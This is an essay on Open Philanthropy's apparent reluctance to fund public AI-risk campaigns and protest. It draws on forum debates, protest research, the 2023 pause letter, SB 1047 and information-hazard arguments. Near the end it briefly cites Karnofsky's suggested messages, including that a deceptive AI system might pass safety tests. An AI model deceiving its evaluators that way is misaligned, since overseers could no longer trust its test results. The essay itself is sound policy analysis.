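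Open Philanthropy turned this programme into an independent organisation in 2021, after spending more than $130 million on it. Robinson and Berger (2021) explained in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that they thought global aid charities could do more good per dollar. They did not blame campaigning, and they praised the criminal justice team's work. Open Philanthropy gave the new organisation about $50 million to get started.

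### What is different about AI

The table compares these campaigns with the demand for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems.

| | Cage-free eggs | More housing in California | Closing Rikers | Pausing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop buying eggs from caged hens | Allow more homes | Close one jail complex | Stop developing the most powerful systems for a time |
| Who can grant it | Each food company | State and local governments | New York's leaders | Each company for its own models, but governments for the whole industry |
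| Agreement on the goal | Broad among major farm animal groups, with some dissent | Fairly wide | Staff were confident but admitted they could be wrong | Little agreement among experts in 2021 on whether slower AI progress would help |
| Campaigners' record | Earlier victories over companies | A state law in 2017 | New groups with experienced leaders | Groups active only since 2023 |

This comparison is mostly an inference from the grants. Of the differences, staff have best documented the lack of agreement on goals. When they wrote about AI governance in 2020 and 2021, they stressed uncertainty about whether a given action would help or harm, and a governance staff member later called the demand for a pause "complicated".

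Staff have also mentioned track records. The same staff member, writing online in a personal capacity, said Open Philanthropy had funded policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the policy analyst Sam Hammond, who both had a strong record of communicating policy ideas to important audiences. The staff member also said it would be exciting to see people with a strong record in animal campaigns apply similar techniques to AI policy, so at least one person on the governance team apparently had no objection to those techniques. The Rikers grants show that a new organisation could still get money if its leaders had enough experience.

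The argument that AI companies are harder to pressure comes mainly from people outside Open Philanthropy. A supermarket can change its egg supplier and remain competitive, especially if its rivals do the same, but an AI company that stops training new models may fall behind. One campaigner who left The Humane League to explore campaigning on AI worried that pressure works only when a campaign can cost a company more than giving in would. Others in the same discussion suggested that fierce competition might help campaigners, because even a small disruption could be expensive.

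AI campaigners can also make smaller demands. The Midas Project, a nonprofit whose founder had worked in animal advocacy, launched its first major campaign against Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, calling on it to publish a safety policy, as nearly all the leading AI companies had already done. This demand is much closer to the cage-free model than a global pause is, because one company could meet it and anyone could check whether it had. The group warned potential donors that some philanthropic institutions would find such campaigns hard to fund for reputational and strategic reasons, but it didn't name any. The difficulty of pausing AI therefore can't explain a reluctance to fund every kind of AI campaign.

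Personal contacts may be part of the explanation. Cockburn already knew the people behind the Rikers campaign, and Berger heard about Trauss's new organisation from Trauss herself. If the AI staff mostly knew researchers and officials, they would have come across fewer promising campaigners.

### What staff have said about AI protest

The clearest statement about protest concerns AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers work on AI safety projects. Some of its leaders had joined Stop AI protests. During the camp's 2025 round, a former participant wrote a post about the camp's trouble raising money, and suggested that funding it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of one leader's public positions.

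The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated the camp, replied that the protests were not a factor in the decision to decline it, and that leaders' involvement in protests was quite unlikely to be a significant factor on its own for AI safety talent programmes. The former participant then corrected the post.

This is first-hand evidence about a real decision, and it contradicts the claim that Open Philanthropy would reject anyone associated with protest. But the camp wanted money for a training programme, so the reply doesn't show how staff would treat a request to fund demonstrations. Protest could also still count against an applicant in combination with other concerns. The former participant linked to a post as evidence of the leader's views, but the team had made its decision before that post appeared, so the case is a poor test of how staff react to such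 views.

Another of the camp's organisers said its association with this leader did make funding harder to get, and that some people had donated anonymously to protect their reputations. The association may have deterred other donors but not Open Philanthropy.

The governance staff member quoted above was more positive about one protest. Activists demonstrating at Meta over open-source AI handed employees copies of a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The staff member thought this "seemed good" because it might start productive thinking inside the company, but was unsure what to make of PauseAI's work overall.

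The commenter stressed unusually strongly that this was a personal view, and said that many advocacy efforts might be worthwhile without being right for Open Philanthropy, which had a higher bar and was sometimes the wrong funder for a project. Even the praise for the protest is compatible with a preference for experts, since the protest appealed to the commenter because it put a research paper in front of people who worked at an AI company.

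## Would public campaigns provoke a backlash?

In 2016, Karnofsky worried that publicity could turn AI researchers against safety work. By 2024, PauseAI and other groups were demanding a halt to AI development, and Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy's governance team argued that radical demands could discredit everyone working on AI risk. Both worried about backlash, in which a campaign loses support for its own cause or its allies.

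Research on other movements supports part of this worry. Disruptive protest usually makes people like the protesters less, and in some studies it also reduces support for their cause. There is much less evidence that a lawful campaign with a radical demand harms its moderate allies. Most of the research is about the general public, whereas Levin was mainly worried about policymakers.

### Levin's case for small wins

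Levin made his argument on April 30, 2024, in *tlevin's Quick takes*, a collection of his short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was about the Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously. Campaigners often assume they can shift this range. In their theory, if enough people demand a worldwide halt to AI development, a law requiring licences for the largest models will start to look moderate.

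Levin thought people in AI safety policy relied too much on this picture and too little on others, including:

- **The ratchet effect.** A ratchet turns in only one direction. In the same way, a small reform can be hard to reverse, and it leaves a shorter distance to the ideal policy.
- **Poisoning the well.** A bad first impression can make listeners dismiss later arguments, even from other people.
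- **Clown attacks.** People may reject an idea because they associate it with supporters who look ridiculous.

Levin reasoned that policymakers have to assess many proposals quickly, so they look at whether the people behind a proposal seem credible and whether there is a consensus for it. A group that demands something extreme could therefore make its whole side look unreasonable. His impression was that the more effective people in Washington tend to seek small wins that are good in themselves, rather than opening with their ideal policy and then making concessions.

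He admitted that the Overton window could in theory describe a backlash, since a demand from outside the window might narrow it. But he thought the metaphor made this hard to see, because people who try to open a window rarely close it by accident.

Levin was tentative about this. He thought the best mix might include both approaches, knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and asked readers for studies rather than anecdotes.

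The same fear had been common in the field for years. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, recalled that people in AI safety used to avoid seeking popular support or regulation. They expected the public not to understand the issue, and politicians to think they were crazy and stop listening. Elmore decided that these concerns no longer applied once the Overton window had moved, and was surprised that others were less enthusiastic about campaigning.

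According to his forum profile, Levin was a programme associate who helped allocate the governance money and posted in a personal capacity unless he said otherwise. He had earlier given a different reason for Open Philanthropy's slow start in funding advocacy. In a December 2023 comment on his own post, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, he described its strategy as "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but said it had taken time to get enough staff to understand the opportunities and begin funding them.

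### Doubts about calling for a pause

That comment was part of an exchange with Akash, a forum user who often met policymakers and thought Open Philanthropy was too wary of advocacy. On December 21, 2023, Akash asked Levin for his opinion of PauseAI and several other groups. Levin almost certainly wrote the reply, since it answers Akash's questions in turn and comes from someone at Open Philanthropy. The same personal comment includes the praise for the protest at Meta.

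The reply was positive about raising awareness of AI's catastrophic potential. But it called the demand for a pause complicated, partly because "pause" can refer to many policies, some better than others. The politics were also uncertain. The public seemed to support a pause, but demanding one might backfire with the experts policymakers were likely to trust. It might also start a useful discussion of narrower proposals.

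On this view, a popular campaign could still fail if it annoyed leading AI scientists whom officials then asked for advice. Public support might not count for much in that case, so a poll showing that most people favour a pause would not resolve this concern.

In his reply, Levin made a related criticism of Control AI, a campaign group that had attacked "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. He agreed that these policies were insufficient, but thought that calling them counterproductive, as Control AI had, could discourage companies from adopting them at all.

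Some people had doubts about a pause but did not oppose one. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky was hopeful about a moratorium on building larger AI models, even if it began with fairly weak enforcement and no sign of progress on an international agreement. He thought it would send other countries a strong signal that the threat was serious, though he had "very low confidence" in this view. He separately considered a pause based on executive orders that would probably not last. His support depended on details that protest slogans rarely include.

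### What people who meet policymakers replied

People with experience in Washington replied to Levin's April 2024 post. One of them, Akash, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers from outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings or made meetings feel like a waste of time. Nobody complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval. Akash concluded that advocates lose credibility by being uninformed or rude, or by having nothing concrete to ask for. Many policymakers were curious about the more speculative dangers, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

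The survey was informal and run by someone who favours advocacy, and it could easily have missed the problem Levin described. A policymaker who thinks a group is extreme may never agree to meet it, and may not want to tell a visiting advocate that advocates are too radical. Still, the survey is more direct evidence about policymakers than Levin had offered.

Levin replied that the two explanations overlap. The more radical or unfamiliar a proposal is, the better its supporters have to explain it. Radical proposals also tend to be more complicated to implement. Amending an existing export control law is fairly simple compared with setting up an agency to license the training of AI models.

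Another commenter, who had long worked in Washington, disputed the idea that small requests do better. Congress now passes fewer bills, and those that pass tend to be large. Some are transformative, such as Obamacare and the Inflation Reduction Act, while others are packages that Congress can't easily refuse, such as the renewal of the aviation regulator's powers. This commenter also doubted that policymakers care much about credibility and consensus, except perhaps in the executive branch. But the packages partly support Levin's view, because legislators attach many small proposals to them.

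Levin's example of patient lobbying was agriculture, where he said lobbyists quietly make friends with everyone and win tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. He also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report information about their most powerful models. He expected the order to give officials experience and legal authority that a later government could expand. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This small win was easier to reverse than a law would have been.

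The two sides also disagreed about how much time was left. Levin accepted that if there were no time to build on small wins, it would be better to take even a 2% chance of getting a policy that would work. He thought this might apply if only about three years remained. With five years, he still preferred to win something in 2024 and something more in 2026, which would put advocates in a better position by 2029. Someone who expected a catastrophe sooner could therefore agree with what he wrote about Washington and still support a radical campaign.

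Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, responded to Levin's request for research by mentioning anchoring, the tendency for the first figure people hear to influence their later judgements. Shops use it when they display an inflated "original" price. Johnston also suggested that some lawmakers might be hiding their concerns about AI because they thought others would disapprove. If so, one person speaking openly could encourage the rest to do the same. He also cited research on the radical flank effect, in which radical groups change the level of support for moderate groups in the same movement. Levin found these points "pretty compelling".

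### Do radical groups harm their moderate allies?

A radical flank could make moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, which would increase support for them. Or it could make people think less of the whole movement, which is what Levin feared.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reported two online experiments that tested both possibilities. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that demanded either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

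When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group was higher, at 5.25 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.01. The second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, produced a similar result, 73.2 compared with 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations.

A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This is the most relevant result for a group like PauseAI, which combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. It doesn't support the idea that an extreme demand makes the public think less of a movement's moderates, but it also suggests that such a demand doesn't help them much. The radical demand did reduce support for the radical group itself. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop caused by radical tactics.

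The design may have favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast between them more obvious. Simpson and colleagues also warned that opponents might persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same group, which could weaken or reverse the effect.

That warning matters for AI because the field is small and many groups have depended on the same funders. If Open Philanthropy paid for both a think tank and a protest group, opponents could use the shared funding to link them. So even a funder that believed in the radical flank effect might prefer someone else to pay for the protests. Open Philanthropy's staff don't make this argument in any of the comments discussed here.

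### The Just Stop Oil study

The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, had the polling firm YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protest about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

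Support for Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites this as evidence of a radical flank effect and puts the increase at about two million supporters. The review is by the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest.

The protests probably explain only part of that increase. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by one point on the survey's scale tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth by 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the expected increase in average support is:

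0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the change. The COP27 climate summit, which began the day before the blockade, may have contributed to the rest. Some of that third may not be due to the protests either, because people who become more interested in climate change might both notice Just Stop Oil and become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

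Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. That is a reason to be cautious about expecting it in AI, since few people could name even one AI safety group.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read about a peaceful march, and others about activists who occupied an office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Reading about the extreme protests did not raise support for a more moderate climate group.

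### Does disruption reduce support for the cause?

People can dislike protesters and still agree with them, so a funder worried about backlash would want to know whether disruption reduces support for the cause as well as for the protesters. Research on this is divided.

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reported six experiments on movements with different politics, including animal rights and anti-abortion groups. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a psychology news site. Extreme protests, such as blocking highways and vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in every experiment and for its central cause in five of the six.

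Later studies of climate protest have often found no damage to the cause. Nylund and colleagues showed descriptions of peaceful rallies or destructive blockades to 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Joly studied obstructive climate protests in a survey experiment.

The table compares the results. A dash means that the outcome was not among the study's main findings.

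| Study | Support for the disruptive group | Support for moderate allies | Support for the cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Fell | – | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Fell | Rose slightly | No detectable change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Rose with awareness of the protests | No significant link with awareness |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | No increase | Fell, most for the most extreme protests |
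| Nylund and colleagues | Fell | – | No evidence of a fall |
| Joly | Public disliked the tactics | – | No significant change |

The most consistent result is that protests damage the protesters' own popularity. The evidence on support for their cause is mixed, but the French experiment deserves considerable weight because of its size. Average effects can also hide differences between groups. In the Just Stop Oil surveys, people who already identified with moderate environmentalists tended to support climate policies more if they were more aware of the group, while sceptics tended to support them less.

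Most of these experiments also used short descriptions written by the researchers. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, points out that people usually learn about protests from coverage that judges them. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, tried to address this by showing British adults real news articles. The team collected every mainstream article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. The preliminary results on environmental attitudes were mixed but mainly positive.

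These studies give a funder a reason to be careful about groups that use blockades, such as Stop AI. They are a much weaker argument against petitions, advertising or lawful marches, because in most of the studies peaceful protest is the moderate option.

### Messages about AI risk

A campaign could also fail because its message doesn't persuade people. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least persuasive of four messages each time.

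Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similar disaster, came last overall. It was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, and that an AI takeover is hard to relate to personal experience. But their test could not detect a backlash, because people had to rank the messages and one theme would come last even if all six increased support for regulation. About 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, so the theme may simply be less motivating than the others.

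The result is awkward for both Open Philanthropy and the protest groups because they care most about catastrophic risk, and a campaign on jobs or children might win support for laws that do little to reduce it. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that avoiding the public also has drawbacks. When voters pay little attention to an issue, powerful institutions and interest groups have more influence over policy, and the technology industry is very good at lobbying. They therefore favour mobilising people around everyday concerns.

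### How do policymakers react?

Levin's argument was about policymakers, and surveys of the public are only indirect evidence of how policymakers would react. A legislator may worry about being associated with an unpopular group even if voters can tell that group apart from its allies. Or they may find a protest useful because it shows that people care about a neglected issue.

*Demonstrating Power* (2017), which Simpson and colleagues cite, is one of the few experiments on politicians themselves. Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television news report about a demonstration. When the crowd was large and united, the politicians thought the issue was more important and moved closer to the protesters' position. Olzak and Soule's 2009 historical research in the United States, which the Climate Emergency Fund cites, similarly found that legislators paid more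 attention to environmental issues after protests increased.

This suggests that protest can influence politicians by showing them what voters want. But the experiment involved ordinary demonstrations, and AI protests have generally been small. A few dozen people outside an AI company could instead give politicians the impression that hardly anyone cares. The experiment also doesn't test the mechanism in Levin's reply to Akash, in which a campaign alienates experts who then influence officials.

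### The 2023 pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to agree on safety rules, and it also called for new regulators. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

Akash considered the letter one of several bold public statements that had done a lot of good. In his 2023 reply, Levin said he thought it had helped in Europe by starting a public conversation and giving policymakers useful background, which made the quieter work of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, more productive, despite some controversy. But in 2024 he was still unsure whether the letter had done more good than harm.

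Some evidence suggests that European politicians noticed the letter. One person who watched the European Parliament debate the EU's AI Act in June 2023 was surprised by how many speakers mentioned the open letters on AI. The wider public seems to have been less interested. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low after the letter, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news reports about AI and suicide in August 2025. If the letter had an effect, it was probably through politicians and journalists rather than through a mass movement.

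The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. Within about two months of the letter, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and hundreds of experts had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from it. Politicians might well have taken up the subject without the letter.

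The opposition is equally hard to trace. In November 2023, France and Germany tried to remove the Act's rules on the most general AI models. Akash attributed this to lobbying by two European AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had commercial reasons to object whether or not anyone had called for a pause. The final agreement kept rules for the most general models.

### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

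A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was not nearly enough. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying an illegal data centre with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Levin was most confident that a radical statement had done damage in the case of "bombing datacenters," which he regularly heard people in policy circles mention as an example of an extreme idea. Sometimes it seemed to make a milder proposal look more reasonable, as the Overton window theory predicts. At other times, people used it to argue that those worried about AI wanted crazy things and should be ignored. Often they took it as a sign that those worried about AI were socially clumsy and didn't understand politics.

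Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's talk of "nuking data centres" had prejudiced people against arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky had not proposed using nuclear weapons, so the comment also shows how a complicated argument can become more extreme as people repeat it. Many people seem to remember the airstrike he discussed better than the international agreement it was meant to enforce.

But Akash thought the article had probably helped. He added that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to make almost any rule look radical, so without the airstrike to quote, they might have found something else. Levin replied that people could use this argument to excuse anything, and that groups with radical strategies have their own incentives to ignore practical constraints.

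The article does not seem to have thoroughly discredited Yudkowsky, since his institute could still get a hearing in government. His co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* began meeting government staff in the summer of 2023, a few months after the article appeared, and the good reception encouraged him to propose the book. He later described elected officials as surprisingly receptive. However, he mostly met people who had agreed to see him, while Levin may have heard more from those who hadn't. Their experiences can't show what officials would have thought if Yudkowsky had left out the airstrike.

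### California's SB 1047

The third case, California's SB 1047, was an ordinary bill that did not call for a pause. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over serious harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors.

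Yudkowsky's co-author thinks the bill was too timid. He had advised its supporters to focus openly on the danger of extinction and write stronger rules to match. He recalls expecting this to make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public debate. In his view, the bill treated AI as a problem that annual safety reports could mostly solve, and discouraged people from discussing anything worse. It also gave politicians in both parties a chance to harden their opposition to what looked like rules for a normal industry.

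A critic in the same discussion thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. The critic believed the debate in Washington had opened up almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Yudkowsky's co-author agreed that this was part of the explanation, but also credited the people who had spent years presenting arguments and demonstrations to members of Congress.

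SB 1047 shows that even a fairly modest proposal can meet fierce opposition. Companies fight rules that would cost them money, however politely advocates ask for them. This weakens the case for avoiding public campaigns as a way to prevent a backlash, but it doesn't show that a bolder request would have met less resistance.

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, Davidmanheim (2026) is sceptical of attempts to manage the debate in this way. He criticises people who say something weaker about AI than they believe, hoping to prepare the public for their real view. His criticism applies most directly to cautious insiders, but a campaigner who makes an extreme demand only to help a moderate one is also trying to steer public opinion.

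In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. Someone who agrees with Levin could see this as proof that small requests succeed where larger ones fail. A campaigner could reply that SB 53 looked moderate only because SB 1047 had come first.

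## Did it try to control the message or limit the spread of dangerous ideas?

A funder might avoid mass advocacy because of what campaigners would tell people, as well as how people would react. It might doubt that the campaigners' claims would be accurate, want a whole movement to stick to one message, or want to keep true but dangerous information from spreading. These motives are easy to confuse because each could lead a funder to prefer a careful report to a slogan.

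Open Philanthropy staff have publicly worried about accuracy, but there is little sign that they wanted everyone to say the same thing. No known public statement from the organisation gives dangerous information as a reason to avoid AI campaigns. Karnofsky, then its co-CEO, came closest to giving this reason on his personal blog in 2023.

### Accurate claims

In his December 2023 reply to Akash, Levin worried that PauseAI and similar activists sometimes "overstate or simplify their claims". He didn't give an example.

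He wanted advocates to avoid misleading implications as well as false statements, and to be clear about how confident they were and how strong their evidence was. He was "very, very nervous about getting short-term victories by making bad arguments". He noted that even Congress had complained that arguments about AI safety lacked rigour, though he disagreed with most of its examples.

Levin thought some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research. For example, someone can take an idea that only specialists can follow and explain it clearly enough for academics, officials and the public to criticise or adopt it. This favours writers over people who organise marches, but it doesn't rule out marches. He mainly advised people to choose the kind of advocacy they are good at and do it well. These were his personal views, and he didn't say that any group had lost a grant because of inaccuracy.

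A later argument about Control AI shows how hard this standard can be to apply. The group once campaigned against deepfakes. In the comments on *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), a critic called that campaign misleading because they thought it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour, who devised Control AI's current strategy, denied this and said the full arguments were in a report on the campaign's website. The dispute has no known connection to an Open Philanthropy decision, but a funder might expect to be drawn into disputes like it.

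### A common message

Muehlhauser's 2024 post about misconceptions is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy did not seek agreement among its grantees. He wrote that its AI teams spent almost no time arguing for particular policies. They funded many people and organisations to develop, debate and promote ideas, and these grantees often wanted different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

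Muehlhauser was answering critics, so he had a reason to present Open Philanthropy as tolerant. One commenter accepted that it worked with people who criticised it, but guessed that Good Ventures was less willing to. Still, Muehlhauser linked to examples of grantees contradicting one another in public, which outsiders can check.

A funder that is comfortable with experts who disagree can still be uneasy about a mass campaign, because nobody controls a slogan once thousands of volunteers, journalists and opponents are repeating it.

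Davidmanheim's 2026 essay on the Overton window uses "Defund the Police" as an example. Activists adopted the slogan in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. According to the essay, they hoped it would make milder reforms look moderate, such as moving some police money to social services. Republican strategists attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and moderate Democrats spent two years distancing themselves from it. Polls found it unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the underlying aims. A commenter replied that some people who used the slogan may have meant it literally, and would have misrepresented their views by asking for less. Even so, their opponents strongly influenced how the public understood it.

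Open Philanthropy's staff have not given this loss of control as a reason for avoiding AI campaigns, so that explanation is an inference. The cage-free campaigns show that the problem is manageable when the demand is simple, but "Pause AI" is much easier to reinterpret than "cage-free".

A funder also doesn't gain control of a message by staying away. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that people in AI safety condemned. It says the attacker was motivated by the same "doomer" writings that had inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. It suggests the attack may have been foreseeable, because people worried about extinction had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. If so, a well-run mass movement might have made the message less likely to inspire violence.

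### What is an information hazard?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. An exaggerated claim about AI may do harm, but it is not an information hazard because it is not true. A campaign could therefore meet Levin's standard of accuracy and still be dangerous in this sense.

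Bostrom distinguished several forms, including:

- **Data hazards**, where the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazards**, where a general idea is enough, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb.
- **Attention hazards**, where the information is already public but drawing attention to it increases the risk.

A campaign about AI risk would not teach anyone how to build a powerful system, so the relevant form is an attention hazard. It could work like this:

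1. Campaigners warn that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone.
2. A company or government accepts that AI will be powerful, but not that it will be hard to control.
3. It decides to build powerful AI before its rivals do.
4. The rivals speed up in response, and everyone has less time for safety work.

If Transformer's account of Altman is right, something like this has already happened, and the warnings helped create a leading AI developer. But there was no mass campaign at the time. Altman was responding to the writings of a small intellectual community, which suggests that expert communication can carry the same risk.

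### Did Open Philanthropy give this as a reason?

Open Philanthropy's staff knew about the danger of a race. They noted in a 2015 investigation that international relations, including nuclear deterrence, might become less stable if one country expected another to develop advanced military AI. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

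Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of AI risks, said in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that arms races could begin between governments or between companies as powerful people noticed what AI might do. Racing would make accidents more likely, because developers would have less time and money for safety.

Dewey wanted to train experts in AI strategy so that governments and companies would not have to improvise in a panic. He did not conclude that people should keep quiet. When an audience member asked about slowing AI down, he said that there was already so much money and pressure behind AI development that his community had little influence over its speed. By the same reasoning, a little more publicity might not have sped it up much.

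Open Philanthropy's main explanations of its early AI grants also did not make this argument. In 2016, Karnofsky mentioned that institutions might race to deploy AI without enough precautions, but he did not connect this with his worries about publicity. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post on governance grants did not make the argument either. The idea that the organisation avoided AI campaigns because of information hazards is therefore an inference.

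Fear of spreading dangerous ideas also doesn't explain the pattern of grants well. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a think tank that advises defence and intelligence officials. If Open Philanthropy had feared that governments would hear about powerful AI and start racing, CSET's work should have worried it more than a street protest.

The organisation did withhold information about its own grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, it published in-depth accounts of most grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default. In 2023, Levin said that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open it could be without undermining its partners' work. He was talking about protecting grantees, not hiding dangerous ideas. But with this secrecy, staff could also have discussed information hazards without leaving any public trace.

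### Karnofsky's advice on spreading messages

The closest thing to an information-hazard argument is in Karnofsky (2023), *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January post on his personal blog, Cold Takes. 80,000 Hours reports that he went on leave from Open Philanthropy that March, so he was still helping to run it when he wrote the post.

Karnofsky imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to understand, but misses the second and rushes to make sure the right people or countries build powerful AI first. Karnofsky had seen something like this in several significant cases, though he didn't think he should describe them. He worried most about governments, especially their national security staff,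 because he saw them as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

He had limited the spread of his own ideas for this reason. He titled an earlier series of posts "The Most Important Century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people he was worried about. He accepted invitations to appear on podcasts but didn't seek them. He was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, but these efforts concerned his own writing.

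He still argued against silence. He acknowledged the argument that past efforts to raise awareness had increased investment in AI, but he disagreed that they had done more harm than good. Without them, he thought, the world might have had more time, but almost nobody would have known about the risks or been working on them.

He recommended messages that were less likely to encourage a race, such as that AI might turn against the people who build it and that a deceptive system might pass safety tests. He also wanted people to hear that developers should have to show their systems are safe before deploying them.

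He was less encouraging about mass campaigns. He thought that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good, if only because people would associate important ideas with being annoying. He wanted audiences to understand the subject well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed conversation. He therefore preferred that speakers have repeated contact with people who already knew and trusted them, rather than send out "viral blasts", unless they were skilled enough to get subtle ideas across that way.

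But Karnofsky's argument about racing partly favours PauseAI. A general announcement that AI will change the world could easily inspire someone to build it, whereas a demand to stop is much less likely to be taken as encouragement. The post was also advice for people with an audience and didn't discuss grants, so it is weak evidence of why a particular campaign group did not get money, though it is good evidence of what Karnofsky believed.

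### Did caution become concealment?

Some critics think people in AI safety were so careful about their message that they hid their real beliefs. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made this case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He was writing about the policy world in general and did not mention Open Philanthropy.

Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, in a process that could start in as little as three years. Soares thinks that talking only about smaller dangers is useless at best, and can do harm because listeners can tell that the speaker is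 holding something back.

His other evidence was the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. These results suggest that some influential people were ready for a blunt message, but that politicians still saw openly agreeing with it as risky. A friend of his who had worked on SB 1047 pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't prove it would have worked in 2023. The same caveat applies when judging Open Philanthropy's earlier caution.

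Alfour went further and criticized funders too. He argued that the AI safety community keeps finding respectable alternatives to telling people plainly about extinction. Technical people can join an AI company's safety team, policy people can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction, and philanthropists can fund either. He called this tendency "the Spectre" and attributed it to a mixture of fear, self-interest and a taste for clever plans rather than to any one group. When he was raising money for Control AI, people repeatedly asked him why they shouldn't support something "less problematic". He didn't say who they were, so this isn't evidence about Open Philanthropy in particular.

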